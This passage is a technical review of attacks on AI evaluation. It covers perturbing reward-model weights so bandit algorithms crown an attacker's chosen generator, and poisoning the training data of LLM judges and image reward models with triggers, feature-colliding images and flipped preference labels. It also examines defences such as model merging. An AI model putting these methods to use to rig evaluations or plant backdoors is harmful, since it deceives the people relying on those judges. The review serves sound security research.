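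A perturbation that forces a complete planned sequence does not have this problem. If it satisfies all the inequalities together, the first planned pull happens, so the counts used for the second pull are correct, and the same holds for each later pull.

In practice, the later corrections in OSA may do little harm, because they mostly push the best arm's first output further down, which also helps at the earlier steps. This isn't guaranteed, however, and the pseudocode of Hosseini and colleagues goes through the log once and returns the last perturbation without repeating the run. Only a full rerun with the final weights can confirm that the best arm is still not selected. For UCB, the rerun is deterministic and takes little compute, and an attacker who sees the best arm selected can add an inequality at that step and try again. Similarly, a success rate computed during the single pass would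 describe the series of perturbations, not the final one that the evaluator would download.

### Extending the method to neural networks

Most reward models are neural networks, whose scores are not linear in their weights. Hosseini and colleagues therefore use a linear approximation. For weights θ and a small perturbation δ,

score with θ + δ ≈ score with θ + g(x) · δ

where g(x) is the gradient, a vector that records how fast the score of output x changes as each weight changes. The gradient takes the place of the feature vector, and the same quadratic program applies. The number of altered weights takes the place of the number of features d, so the attacker may have millions of dimensions to work with.

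The approximation leaves out curvature, the change in the gradient as the weights move, so its error grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length. It is therefore more accurate for small attacks than for large ones, even on a highly nonlinear network.

To justify the approximation, Hosseini and colleagues appeal to neural tangent kernel theory, which describes how very wide networks behave like linear functions of their weights. They give the error as proportional to 1/W, where W is the network's width, and state the condition in terms of the widest layer.

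Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, obtained a slower rate under stricter conditions. They studied the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. In their simplest network, each of m hidden units contributes to the output with a factor of 1/√m. The units' small contributions to the gradient add up, so the gradient's length stays about the same as the network grows. Their curvature terms stay separate, and the largest shrinks as 1/√m. For deep networks, they proved the same rate up to logarithmic factors, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Increasing that width from 750 to 3,000 would therefore halve the bound on the curvature, whereas an error proportional to 1/W would fall to a quarter.

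The difference between the widest and the narrowest layer matters more than the rate. Liu and colleagues showed that a single narrow layer generally destroys the near-linearity, however wide the others are. A non-linear function at the output, such as one that squeezes the score into a fixed range, also destroys it. Their theorem assumes smooth activation functions, such as tanh, and weights close to a random starting point. But the networks in Hosseini and colleagues' synthetic tests use ReLU, which is not smooth at zero, and training may have moved a downloaded reward model's weights far from their starting point. The theory makes the approximation plausible for some wide networks but does not cover the typical public reward model.

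If the last step of the network is a weighted sum and the attacker changes only the weights of that sum, the score is exactly linear in the perturbation, so the attacker needs no approximation. In other cases, the attacker needs the linear approximation to find a perturbation, but can check whether it works by running the altered network on the log to get the true scores. If the attack narrowly misses, the attacker can try again with a larger margin. In Hosseini and colleagues' experiment with networks of different widths, the attack became fully reliable above 750 hidden units, which is consistent with a linear approximation that fails on narrow networks.

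### Two theorems and a gap in their proofs

In Theorem 3.3, Hosseini and colleagues state that if d is at least KT and each arm's features vary in every direction, then for any chosen sequence of pulls, with probability 1 there is a perturbation that makes UCB follow it. Their proof uses a slightly weaker condition, that there are more features than inequalities.

Theorem 3.4 concerns its size. If the features are independent with variance 1, then with high probability the smallest such perturbation has a length of at most a constant times

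√(T³ · log T · log d / (K · d))

For a fixed number of arms and pulls, this falls almost as fast as 1/√d.

Both proofs replace the inequalities δ · D > R with the equations δ · D = R and rely on one perturbation to satisfy them all. Such a perturbation exists if the vectors D are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Hosseini and colleagues argue that the vectors must be linearly independent because the outputs are random and independent of each other.

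The argument fails for three or more arms. With K = 3 and T = 100, there are 97 × 2 = 194 vectors D. All of them are linear combinations of the feature vectors of the outputs that the algorithm pulls. There are at most 100 of those feature vectors, so the 194 vectors D cannot be linearly independent, no matter how many features there are.

Two consecutive pulls are enough to see the problem. Suppose the plan has A pulled twice in a row, and write a, b and c for the arms' average feature vectors before the first of these pulls. The two inequalities for that pull use the vectors a − b and a − c. The pull changes A's average to a′, so the next two use a′ − b and a′ − c. Now

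(a − b) − (a − c) = c − b = (a′ − b) − (a′ − c)

so any one of the four vectors follows from the other three. The equations for these two pulls also contradict each other, unless B and C happen to have the same number of pulls, because the bonuses change between the pulls while c − b does not.

With two arms, each pull adds only one inequality, and each inequality includes an output that the earlier ones did not. The vectors are then independent as long as the outputs are, so the argument that a perturbation exists holds.

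The same gap affects Theorem 3.4. Its proof divides by the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the vectors D. A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in a particular direction. The smallest one is zero when the rows are dependent, as they are for three or more arms, so the proof gives no finite bound in that case. The proof also uses the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix where it needs the smallest singular value, but this error is harmless because it changes the result by at most a factor of two.

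Hosseini and colleagues posted the paper in February 2026 and do not seem to have released a later version with corrected proofs. Zeng and colleagues describe the attack in their October 2026 review of earlier work without mentioning the problem.

### A repair: setting every score separately

The theorem may still be true despite the gap in its proof. The attacker only needs to satisfy the inequalities, which can be compatible even when the equations derived from them contradict each other. There is also a simpler way to show that a perturbation exists.

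A run of T pulls uses T stored outputs. If the feature vectors of these outputs, rather than the differences D, are linearly independent, which requires d to be at least T, the attacker can choose any T scores and find a perturbation δ that produces exactly those scores. The perturbation must satisfy T equations of the form (w + δ) · x = desired score, one for each output, and independence guarantees a solution. Changing the weights then gives the attacker the same power as writing the scores directly into the log, which Liu and Shroff's attacker can do from the start.

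The remaining step is to show that the attacker can produce any given sequence of pulls by choosing the scores. The attacker first assigns a threshold to every pull after the first round, each slightly lower than the one before. After each pull of an arm, the attacker finds that arm's next pull in the plan and sets the arm's running mean so that its UCB score will equal that pull's threshold when the pull comes. The attacker can set the running mean to any value by choosing the arm's latest score. To move the mean from p to q with the n-th output, the attacker gives that output a score of nq − (n − 1)p.

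The algorithm then always selects the scheduled arm, whose UCB score equals the current threshold. The bonus of a waiting arm only grows, so every other arm's score is still below the threshold it is due to reach later, and that threshold is lower than the current one.

In the three-model example, suppose the attacker wants pulls 4 to 6 to go to C, A and C, although C is by far the worst model. Let the thresholds be 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, and schedule B for pull 7 at 4.7 and A for pull 8 at 4.6. The first outputs of A, B and C then need scores of 3.23, 2.81 and 3.52, compared with the original 3.0, 2.4 and 1.0. The second outputs of C and A need scores of 3.55 and 3.18.

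| Pull | Threshold | UCB score, A | UCB score, B | UCB score, C | Arm pulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.72 | 4.29 | 5.00 | C |
| 5 | 4.9 | 4.90 | 4.47 | 4.71 | A |
| 6 | 4.8 | 4.47 | 4.60 | 4.80 | C |

This construction works for any number of arms and any sequence. Its perturbation is not the shortest, but it shows that the quadratic program has a solution, and the solver can then look for the shortest one. The construction also needs fewer features than Theorem 3.3 requires. With three arms and 100 pulls, 100 features are enough, compared with the theorem's 300.

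The theorem needs a stronger condition, because features that vary in every direction don't guarantee independent outputs with probability 1. If every feature could only be 0 or 1, for example, two outputs might be identical by chance. A continuous distribution rules this out, and an attacker with the log can check whether the outputs are independent. The same argument applies to a neural network's gradients, as far as the linear approximation holds, so the attacker must be able to change at least T weights.

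### How the length falls with dimension

The repair also accounts for the 1/√d in Theorem 3.4. If the features are independent with variance 1, each output's feature vector has a length of about √d, and when d is much larger than T, the vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. Moving one score by one point then takes a perturbation of length 1/√d and hardly affects the other scores. The perturbations for different outputs are nearly at right angles too, so their lengths combine as in Pythagoras' theorem. The total is about

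(length of the vector of score changes) / √d

For a fixed number of pulls T, the score changes the attacker needs do not depend on the number of features d. If the attacker has to move 100 scores by one point each, the vector of changes has length √100 = 10, and the perturbation has a length of about 0.3 with 1,000 features and 0.1 with 10,000. The perturbation shrinks in this way for any number of arms, as long as T stays fixed while d grows. The approximation breaks down as T approaches d, because the feature vectors are no longer nearly at right angles.

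The formula also converts between the two measures of the perturbation's size, the length of the change in rewards and the length of the change in weights. With independent features, the length in weights is smaller by a factor of √d. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 dimensions therefore shrinks the change in weights, but the logged scores move just as far. A shorter change in weights is no harder to notice when comparing the stored outputs' scores under the original and altered reward models, but it is harder to notice when testing the altered model on other outputs, because the score of a new output typically shifts by about the length of that change.

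Theorem 3.4's formula is much less useful for estimating how large a perturbation has to be. For T = 100, K = 3 and d = 1,000, with the unknown constant set to 1, it gives about 100. A further factor in the proof, which approaches 1 as d grows, raises this to about 175. The original weight vector w has a length of about 1, so a perturbation of length 100 would replace the reward model altogether. The bound covers every possible sequence of pulls, which partly explains why it is so far above the estimate of 0.11 for merely blocking the best arm. With the constant still at 1, the model would need about 26 million features for the bound to fall below the length of w.

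## Controlled experiments on synthetic data and public image reward models

Hosseini and colleagues tested their attack on synthetic data and on images from five public generators, scored by two public reward models. For the synthetic data, they built the arms themselves and knew which one was best. The attack succeeded in nearly every synthetic test and for most of the image prompts. However, the paper never defines success, and the significance of these results depends on that definition.

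### Linear reward models

Hosseini and colleagues tested three versions of the attack on synthetic data. The full-trajectory version forces a planned sequence of pulls, the trajectory-free version blocks the best arm, and Online Score-Aware (OSA) is the shortcut for blocking the best arm. Against UCB with a linear reward model, all three had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% for every number of arms and features tested.

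This result was nearly certain in advance because a suitable perturbation exists whenever the outputs' feature vectors are linearly independent. The linear tests therefore mainly confirm that the code works.

The experiments also confirm that the perturbation shrinks as the number of features grows. With three arms and 100 pulls, both its length and its largest entry fell quickly while the attack success rate stayed at 100%. With few features, OSA's perturbation was slightly longer than the best possible one, but the difference shrank as features were added.

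The paper's text gives numerical lengths for the change to the weight vector only in tests on two bandit algorithms designed to tolerate corrupted rewards. With 1,000 features, the lengths were about 0.2 and 0.3, the same order of magnitude as the earlier estimate of 0.11 for blocking the best arm under UCB. If the original weight vector has length 1, as in the paper's theorems, this is a change of 20–30%, which is not tiny.

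OSA was much faster than the other two versions, as expected, because it collects few inequalities. But the comparison may exaggerate its advantage. In the pseudocode, the full-trajectory and trajectory-free attacks solve the quadratic program again at every step, even though the attacker could write down all the inequalities before the run and solve once. With five arms and 100 pulls, they solve 95 programs of increasing size and use only the last solution. By the paper's running-time formula, this takes roughly 24 to 32 times as long as solving the last program alone.

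### Neural reward models and other bandit algorithms

The neural reward models in the synthetic tests had one hidden layer with ReLU activations. Hosseini and colleagues trained them on 80% of the log to predict the dot product of an output's features with the best arm's mean. The networks thus learned to imitate a linear reward model, a far simpler task than predicting human taste. A downloaded reward model would also normally have been trained on data other than the evaluator's log.

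All three versions of the attack again had an ASR of 100% against UCB. In a separate test with 100 pulls, the attack succeeded every time only when the network had more than 750 hidden units. The failures in narrower networks were probably due to errors in the linear approximation, since even a network with 1,000 input features and 100 hidden units has 100,100 weights that can be changed, and the attack has to satisfy at most a few hundred inequalities.

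The attacks on explore-then-commit (ETC) and epsilon-greedy also reached 100%, with three or five arms and 100 pulls. Computing power is not an obstacle at this scale. For linear reward models with up to 10,000 features, the reported calculation time rounds to zero. For networks with 3,000 or 6,000 hidden units, it was 3 to 9 seconds against ETC and 12 to 22 seconds against epsilon-greedy, assuming the paper gives times in minutes and seconds.

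### What the success rate measures

When Hosseini and colleagues added random noise to the weights, the attack success rate stayed near its initial level of about 25%.

An ASR of 25% without an attack is odd. If ASR is the share of runs in which the best arm loses, the unattacked algorithm picked a wrong arm in a quarter of runs, and the evaluation was already unreliable. If it is the share of steps at which the algorithm pulls any other arm, 25% may just be UCB's normal exploration.

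Defining attack success rate (ASR) as the share of steps fits the image results better, since each prompt has its own ASR, often above 90% but below 100%. UCB makes the same choices every time it runs on a fixed log, so if each run counted as one trial, a single run per prompt could only score 0% or 100%.

The epsilon-greedy result doesn't quite fit, however. The attack doesn't change random pulls, and with three arms and 100 pulls, an average of about 0.3 to 3 random pulls would land on the best arm. An ASR of exactly 100% suggests that Hosseini and colleagues left random pulls out of the count or rounded the result.

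If ASR is a share of steps, its value without an attack depends heavily on how much the best arm's score exceeds the others. The calculation in the table is not from the paper. It assumes UCB with five arms, 100 pulls, no noise in the scores, and equal scores for the four inferior arms.

| Lead of the best arm (points) | Share of steps after the first round that go to other arms |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 21% |
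| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 59% |
| 0 | 80% |

A baseline ASR of 25% would be consistent with the best arm leading by slightly under one point. If the arms were evenly matched, the ASR would be 80% even without an attack on the reward model. An ASR of 95% is therefore much more impressive when the best arm has a clear lead.

### Two public reward models

The image tests used ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor from LAION, a nonprofit that releases open datasets and models. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) studied who uses the predictor and what it rewards. They audited a later, "improved" release than the one Hosseini and colleagues cite.

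Developers use the predictor both to grade generated images and to choose training data. LAION used it to select a dataset of about 1.2 billion images, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on that dataset. Three of the five candidates in the attack experiment are versions of Stable Diffusion, so the predictor may have influenced the training of some of the models it scored.

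The predictor also scores some artistic styles higher than others. In a collection of mostly modern art, the median score was 5.87 for realist works and 4.96 for abstract expressionist ones. Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings behind the predictor mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. The "best" arm in the experiment is the one whose images this predictor scores highest, which may not be the best image generator by other standards.

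Hosseini and colleagues used 30 prompts from the public benchmark GenAI-Bench. They treated the images for each prompt as a separate log and ran OSA on it. They don't say which of the reward models' weights they altered. If these belonged to a final weighted sum, the attack needed no linear approximation.

The ASR was between 90% and 100% for about 80% of the 30 prompts, or roughly 24. With so few prompts, the true share could plausibly be between 63% and 90%. The text doesn't discuss the remaining prompts, where the linear approximation may have failed or OSA's later corrections may have undone earlier ones.

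It also does not report the ASR on these prompts without an attack, which may have been high. After 100 total pulls, UCB gives an arm that has been pulled once a bonus of 3.0 points. Taylor and colleagues found that median scores across the departments of the Metropolitan Museum of Art ranged from 4.29 for Greek and Roman art to 5.73 for European paintings, a gap about half the size of that bonus. Two image generators given the same prompt probably differ by less than the museum gap. If the evaluator feeds raw aesthetic scores into UCB, 100 pulls may be too few to separate the candidates, and most pulls would go to inferior arms anyway. Hosseini and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled the scores.

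### From Stable Diffusion 3 to Openjourney

The run in which Openjourney replaced Stable Diffusion 3 as the winner doesn't have this problem, because Hosseini and colleagues plot it with and without the attack. Without the attack, UCB consistently chose Stable Diffusion 3, which had the highest aesthetic scores.

The mathematics suggests why Openjourney could end up as the winner even though OSA only tries to block Stable Diffusion 3. Each inequality has the form δ · D > R, where D is the runner-up's average feature vector minus that of Stable Diffusion 3. For a set of such inequalities, the shortest perturbation is always a weighted sum of the vectors D:

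δ = λ₁D₁ + λ₂D₂ + …, with every λ at least zero

It therefore tends to raise the scores of images that resemble those from the runners-up and lower the scores of images that resemble those from Stable Diffusion 3. A generator that is the runner-up in several of these inequalities gets most of the benefit. Openjourney may have been that generator, but the paper does not list the runner-up at each step.

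The attack could generalize better on real images than on the synthetic data. In the synthetic example with 1,000 features, nearly all of D was noise specific to a few outputs, so the perturbation had almost no effect on fresh data. But image generators have recognizable styles, and 100 images generated from the same prompt have much in common, so D could contain a large, stable difference in style. The altered predictor might then prefer Openjourney's new images too.

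It would be easy to check whether Openjourney still wins on new images by generating them with seeds 101 to 200 and scoring them with the altered weights. Hosseini and colleagues report no such test. If it did still win, an evaluator could not avoid the attack by generating new outputs, but the change would be easier to notice on other data.

### A reward model with random weights

Hosseini and colleagues also attacked a neural network with random weights, changing only one hidden layer. Such a network has learned nothing about images, so the generator it scores highest is arbitrary. The distribution of ASR across prompts was still close to those for ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor.

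One explanation is that the attack requires only many adjustable weights and few pulls, and a random network has both. The attack would then not depend on a flaw in what the two public models learned, and training a reward model on better human ratings would not protect it.

But the result would look the same if the ASR were high on all three models without an attack. A random network could give all five generators similar scores, since it isn't trained to prefer any of them. UCB would then pull them almost equally often and reach an ASR near 80% with no attack. The unattacked ASR for each model would help distinguish between the two explanations.

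### How much rankings change without an attacker

Image rankings also change by chance. In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan (2025) used each of four generators to make one image for each of 1,000 prompts, and repeated this with three random seeds. They scored the images with CLIPScore, VQAScore and DSGScore, three common measures of how well an image matches its prompt.

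Stable Diffusion 3 came first in all nine rankings. VQAScore gave the same order every time, while each of the other two measures swapped one pair of neighbors:

| Measure and generator | Seed 42 | Seed 3407 | Seed 5096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, PixArt-Sigma | 25.78 | 25.71 | 25.75 |
| CLIPScore, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 25.76 | 25.58 | 25.76 |
| DSGScore, PixArt-Sigma | 90.52 | 90.53 | 89.99 |
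| DSGScore, Stable Diffusion XL | 89.68 | 90.04 | 90.44 |

Zhang and Wan argue that narrow margins can't fully explain why model rankings changed between seeds. With seed 3407, the CLIPScore gap between PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.13) was larger than the gap between PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion XL (0.10), yet only the first pair changed order between seeds. This is weak evidence, because there were only three seeds and both gaps were tiny. The simpler explanation is that chance can reverse the order of models with nearly equal scores.

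Studies of newer generators show a similar pattern. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), which tests long text in images, compared three independent generations for the same 200 prompts. Two close pairs of models swapped places, including GPT-Image-2, which averaged 97.9 out of 100, and Nano-Banana-Pro, while five models kept their positions. In *KnowVis* (2026), rerunning the same judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, moved Qwen Image 2.0 from fifth to third among ten generators, and no model moved more than two places.

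In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) found that the Fréchet distance changed by about 0.4% when the same network generated new images and by about 1.3% when the network was retrained with a different seed. They recommend treating differences below 1.3% as inconclusive. Someone choosing between finished models only needs to consider the 0.4% variation, because the models will not be retrained.

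Chance thus mostly reorders models that are nearly equal, whereas the attack displaced a generator that UCB had consistently chosen. The comparison is not exact, because Zhang and Wan averaged over 1,000 prompts and the run with Openjourney used one. Rankings on individual prompts are much less predictable. Stable Diffusion 3 led Stable Diffusion XL by about 4.5 points on VQAScore, but scored higher on only about 60% of prompts. In a comparison that counted wins on five random prompts, Stable Diffusion XL would come out ahead about 32% of the time.

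An attack is somewhat harder to detect when two models are nearly tied, because a change of winner looks like ordinary variation. It also takes less manipulation, since halving the gap between the arms in the two-arm example halves the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the winner. But the evaluator loses little by picking the worse of two nearly equal models, unless the attacker's preferred model has some other defect.

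Scores can change even when an image looks the same. Zhang and Wan added 1 to every pixel value below the maximum of 255 in images generated by Stable Diffusion 3. CLIPScore changed by an average of 0.74 points per image, more than the 0.63-point gap between the first and last of the four generators run with the same seed. VQAScore changed by 0.44 on average and by up to 10.36. Some of these changes will cancel out over 1,000 images, but a short bandit run averages over far fewer.

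### Untested settings

Hosseini and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each prompt, but an evaluator would normally download one reward model and use it for all 30. To block the best arm on every prompt, a single perturbation would have to satisfy the inequalities from all 30 runs at once, up to 30 × 95 = 2,850. This may well be possible if the attacker can change several thousand weights. If the feature vectors for different prompts are nearly orthogonal, the combined perturbation would be about √30 ≈ 5.5 times as long as one for a single prompt.

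An evaluator who wants one overall winner might also average the scores of all 3,000 images from each generator, which would be much harder to attack. In the earlier two-arm example with 1,000 features, the smallest perturbation has length 0.05 with five outputs per arm. With 3,000 outputs per arm, it would have length 0.61 and would have to remove three quarters of the better arm's real advantage. The image experiments don't include this case, although it is closer to how people usually rank generators.

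In all these experiments, the attacker knows the log exactly. One could test a less informed attacker by calculating the perturbation on images from one set of seeds and running the bandit on images from another. The paper's shuffling defence gives only indirect evidence about this case, since it changes the order of the outputs but not the outputs themselves. It would also help to know how well the altered reward models still agree with human ratings, because an evaluator might check this before trusting a downloaded model.

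The five image generators are several years older than the models in *KnowVis* and *TextCanvasBench*. This probably matters little, because the attack depends on the features of the outputs, not their quality. The omission of language models matters more. Hosseini and colleagues mention them as a reason to study bandit evaluation, but none of their logs contains text. Reward models for text often have billions of weights, which leaves plenty of room for a perturbation, but nobody seems to have tried this attack on one.

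No one seems to have replicated the study. The AI security company Promptfoo describes the attack in a catalogue entry, *High-Dim Bandit Reward Hijack*, and notes that independent reproduction "is not documented". The entry is not a careful source, since it also states that the attacker needs no access to the evaluation data, although the whole calculation depends on the logged data. The image results may have been added later, because the abstract of an earlier version from 2025 mentions neither of the two public reward models.

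Anyone repeating the experiments would have to choose a definition of ASR and correct an error in the OSA pseudocode. The printed version compares the best arm with itself instead of with the runner-up, which gives the impossible condition 0 ≥ 0.000001.

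## Experiments that corrupt the training of judges and reward models

An attacker can also use data poisoning, which means planting or changing training examples so that a judge or reward model learns to favor a certain feature, such as a rare word. The attacker doesn't need the log, but must either have access to the training data or retrain an evaluator and get someone to use it.

### Why a trained preference carries over

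In the earlier two-arm example with 1,000 features and five outputs per arm, a perturbation of length 0.05 eliminated arm 1's one-point lead on the logged outputs but not on new ones.

Suppose the attacker controls arm 2 and adds a marker to all its outputs. The marker shifts their features by 20 units in a direction the original weights ignore. Even with unlimited data and no noise, the squared length of D, the difference between the arms' average features, is now 2 + 20² = 402. The smallest successful perturbation has length 1/√402, again about 0.05, but this one also closes the whole gap on new outputs. It adds about one point to arm 2's average score and changes arm 1's by less than 0.01, so the reward model still scores ordinary outputs normally.

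A real marker may not shift the features by as much as 20. Each feature in the example has a standard deviation of 1, so a shift that large would be obvious to anyone who looked at them.

### A judge that rewards a trigger

In the BadJudge study, Tong and colleagues tested this kind of attack on judges. They trained a Mistral-7B judge on 100,000 examples to score answers from 1 to 5. They also trained the attacker's candidate model, Llama-3-8B, to put a trigger in every answer. The judge then scored the candidate's answers to the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark.

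The trigger was a rare word, a writing style or a type of sentence structure. In the main experiment, Tong and colleagues selected 10% of the judge's training data for poisoning and varied what the attacker could do with it:

- With control of the text only, the attacker adds the trigger to answers that already have the top score.
- With control of the text and the scores, the attacker adds the trigger to random answers and gives them the top score.
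- With full access, the attacker picks answers with lower scores, adds the trigger and raises their scores to 5.

The table gives the candidate's average score from the clean judge and from the poisoned one.

| Attacker's control | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Text and scores | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
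| Full access | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

When the attacker had full access and used a rare word, the judge gave the candidate the top score on 94% of prompts, while GPT-4o-mini gave it an average of about 1.6. Judges built on Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-3-8B were almost as easy to corrupt, with average scores of 4.8 and 4.7.

Full access works best because only the trigger then explains the changed scores. When the attacker controls only the text, the poisoned answers are already good, so the judge can learn to score them highly without relying on the trigger. The weakest attacker also seems to have poisoned fewer examples. The five scores are equally common in the training data, so only about a fifth of the selected answers would have had the top score.

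Tong and colleagues say the weakest attack inflates the score by 20%, apparently because a rise of 1.01 points is 20% of five. That figure applies only to the rare word, since scores fell slightly with the other two triggers. Al Masoud and colleagues repeat it in their survey without this qualification. Small changes in the table mean little, because the clean judge's scores for the same trigger should be about equal in all three rows, but for writing style they range from 1.55 to 2.38.

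### How much accuracy the judge keeps

A poisoned judge is useful to the attacker only if it still seems to work on ordinary answers. Tong and colleagues found that, on answers without a trigger, the clean judge gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini 42.5% of the time. When the attacker had full access, the poisoned judges did so 45% of the time for the rare word, 34% for writing style and 25% for sentence structure. Random guessing among five scores would give 20%, so the judge trained on sentence structure had lost most of its skill. Only the rare word gave the attacker almost complete control without measurably reducing accuracy.

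The results for smaller amounts of poison are less clear. Tong and colleagues write that poisoning 1% of the data, about 1,000 examples, tripled the score from 1.4 to 4.6, but their detailed results show a rise from 2.03 to 4.54, slightly more than double. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini also fell from 45% to 22.5%, close to random guessing. It stayed at 45% with 10% poison and fell to 27.5% with 20%, so the drop probably reflects variation between training runs more than the amount of poison. One percent seems to be enough to plant the trigger, but the resulting judge might fail a basic accuracy check.

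Many judges compare two answers instead of scoring one. When the attacker had full access and used a rare word as the trigger, such a judge preferred the attacker's candidate to the model Gemma-9b in 95% of comparisons, up from 22.5%. But its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 79% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The other two triggers had the opposite effect, and the candidate won only 6–10% of comparisons. An evaluator who tested any of these judges on pairs with a known winner would probably notice the problem.

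### Averaging the weights of two judges

The remedy that Tong and colleagues recommend is model merging, which averages the weights of two models trained from the same starting point:

merged weights = ½ × (weights of judge A) + ½ × (weights of judge B)

Developers already merge a judge that scores single answers with one that compares pairs, to get one that does both. Tong and colleagues merged two such judges, both poisoned. On single answers, the candidate's average score fell from 4.9 to 1.62, and the merged judge never gave it the top score. Its agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45% to 54%.

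Merging worked less well for comparisons. The candidate still won 59% of them, compared with 95% before merging and 22.5% with a clean judge. When the attacker controlled only the text, merging raised the candidate's win rate from 31% to 46%. The abstract's claim that merging reduces attack success to near 0% therefore applies only to single scores.

It is unclear why merging two poisoned judges helps. Tong and colleagues say that averaging dilutes the trigger's effect, but two linear judges that had each learned to add three points for the trigger would still add three points when averaged. Merging may have worked because the two judges had learned different tasks, in which case it might fail for two poisoned judges trained on the same task.

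Merging with a clean model weakens an attack on a linear reward model, because averaging the altered weights with the original ones halves the perturbation. An attack that only just changes the winner would then fail, although an attacker who expected the merge could double the perturbation in advance. An evaluator who has the original weights could also use them without merging.

The alternatives to merging had drawbacks. Further training on clean data lowered the score from 4.9 to 2.79, but it requires data the evaluator can trust. Adding five worked examples to the judge's instructions lowered the score only to 4.65. A detector that looks for out-of-place words flagged 94% of answers containing the rare word, but also 82.5% of answers without it.

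### Image pairs that fool honest annotators

An attacker who changes scores or labels risks being caught if someone checks them. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents BadReward, an attack that leaves the labeling to honest annotators. It targets image reward models, which learn from pairs of images in which a person has picked the better one.

Many of these reward models use a frozen image encoder, a pretrained network that turns an image into features and does not change during training. Only a small network on top of it learns to score the features. The attacker alters the pixels of a good, harmless image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels to bring its features close to those of an image showing something else. Duan and colleagues call this a feature collision. For example, an altered picture of ordinary fruit can have nearly the same features as a picture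 of strawberries.

The attacker submits this image together with a visibly worse one. Annotators correctly choose the better image, but the reward model learns to give strawberry features a high score when the prompt mentions fruit.

Duan and colleagues tried six such associations on two types of reward model. One was ImageReward, which Hosseini and colleagues also attacked, although here the scoring network was trained from scratch. Poisoned pairs made up 2% of the training data. The test prompts were new, and the test images came from generators that had not produced the poisoned pairs. The clean reward models scored the image with the attacker's chosen content higher in 8–56% of test pairs, and the poisoned ones did so in 88–100%. For prompts about traffic accidents, the share of pairs in which ImageReward scored the image with blood higher rose from 8% to 90%.

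In a blind test with 120 poisoned pairs, annotators preferred the altered image in 92% of pairs and flagged fewer than 1% as suspicious. Six statistical detectors, set to wrongly flag 1% of clean pairs, each found fewer than 7% of the poisoned ones. However, the attacker must know which image encoder the reward model uses and be able to submit images for annotation. Duan and colleagues assume this access and do not demonstrate it on a real platform.

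Image generators trained using the poisoned data then produced the chosen content in up to 97% of images for the relevant prompts. In one case, the attack failed to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in anime style, probably because that generator rarely produces such images. But the reward model had still learned to prefer anime cats, so this failure would not protect someone who uses the reward model only to compare generators.

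### Reversed preference labels

An older attack needs no altered images or triggers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, studied an attacker who can only reverse some of the recorded choices between two outputs. The usual training method assumes that a person prefers output y to output x with probability

e^R(y) / (e^R(x) + e^R(y))

where R is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. To promote a target output, the attacker reverses choices in which the losing output resembles the target. Success is the share of other outputs that the target then outscores.

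One reward model, based on the language model LLaMA-7B, was trained on about 30,000 comparisons of how harmful two answers are. Reversing 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, gave the attack a 100% success rate, and the model lost little accuracy. None of the three defences tested on this model had a significant effect. But the result comes from a single run, and the dataset contains many near-identical answers, which makes it easy to find labels to reverse. For a recommendation model, the attack needed 5% of labels reversed to reach 100% success. In two of three simulated robot tasks, reversing 10% gave a success rate of just over 50%.

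Wu and colleagues also used learning theory to ask when an attack calculated on a sample of outputs works on new ones. For a linear reward model with d weights, their formula for a sufficient sample size is

(64/ε²) · [2(d + 1) · ln(12/ε) + ln(4/γ)]

where ε is the allowed loss of success and γ is the probability of a larger loss. With 1,000 weights, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, this comes to about 61 million outputs, far more than the experiments used. The useful part is that the sample has to grow in proportion to the number of weights, which is the opposite of fitting 1,000 weights to five outputs per arm.

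### Later work on label attacks

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) began a theoretical analysis of label attacks. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) calculated the minimum number of label changes needed to produce a given reward model. They found that when the features are fixed during training, having more of them makes the attack harder, which is the reverse of the result for attacks on weights.

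This is because extra features give more freedom to an attacker who changes weights, who has one unknown per feature and must satisfy one inequality per comparison between arms. They restrict an attacker who changes labels, who has one unknown per label and must satisfy one equation per feature.

Kusaka and colleagues used this to reduce the number of reversed labels in an existing attack that makes a language model's answers longer. The models had 3,072 to 5,120 features. With 160,800 comparisons, the attack needed 20–30% fewer reversed labels, but its effect also shrank. The smallest model's answers were 27% longer than normal instead of 55%. With 3,820 comparisons, the number of reversed labels needed did not fall.

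*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that, for a linear reward model, reversing a preference label changes the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the current weights are. Let z be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let p be the predicted probability that the winner wins. The pair contributes −(1 − p)z to the gradient before the reversal and pz after it, a difference of z. An attacker can therefore add up the effects of many reversals without retraining the model. On the defensive side, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) derives limits on how far a given number of reversed labels can distort the gradient.

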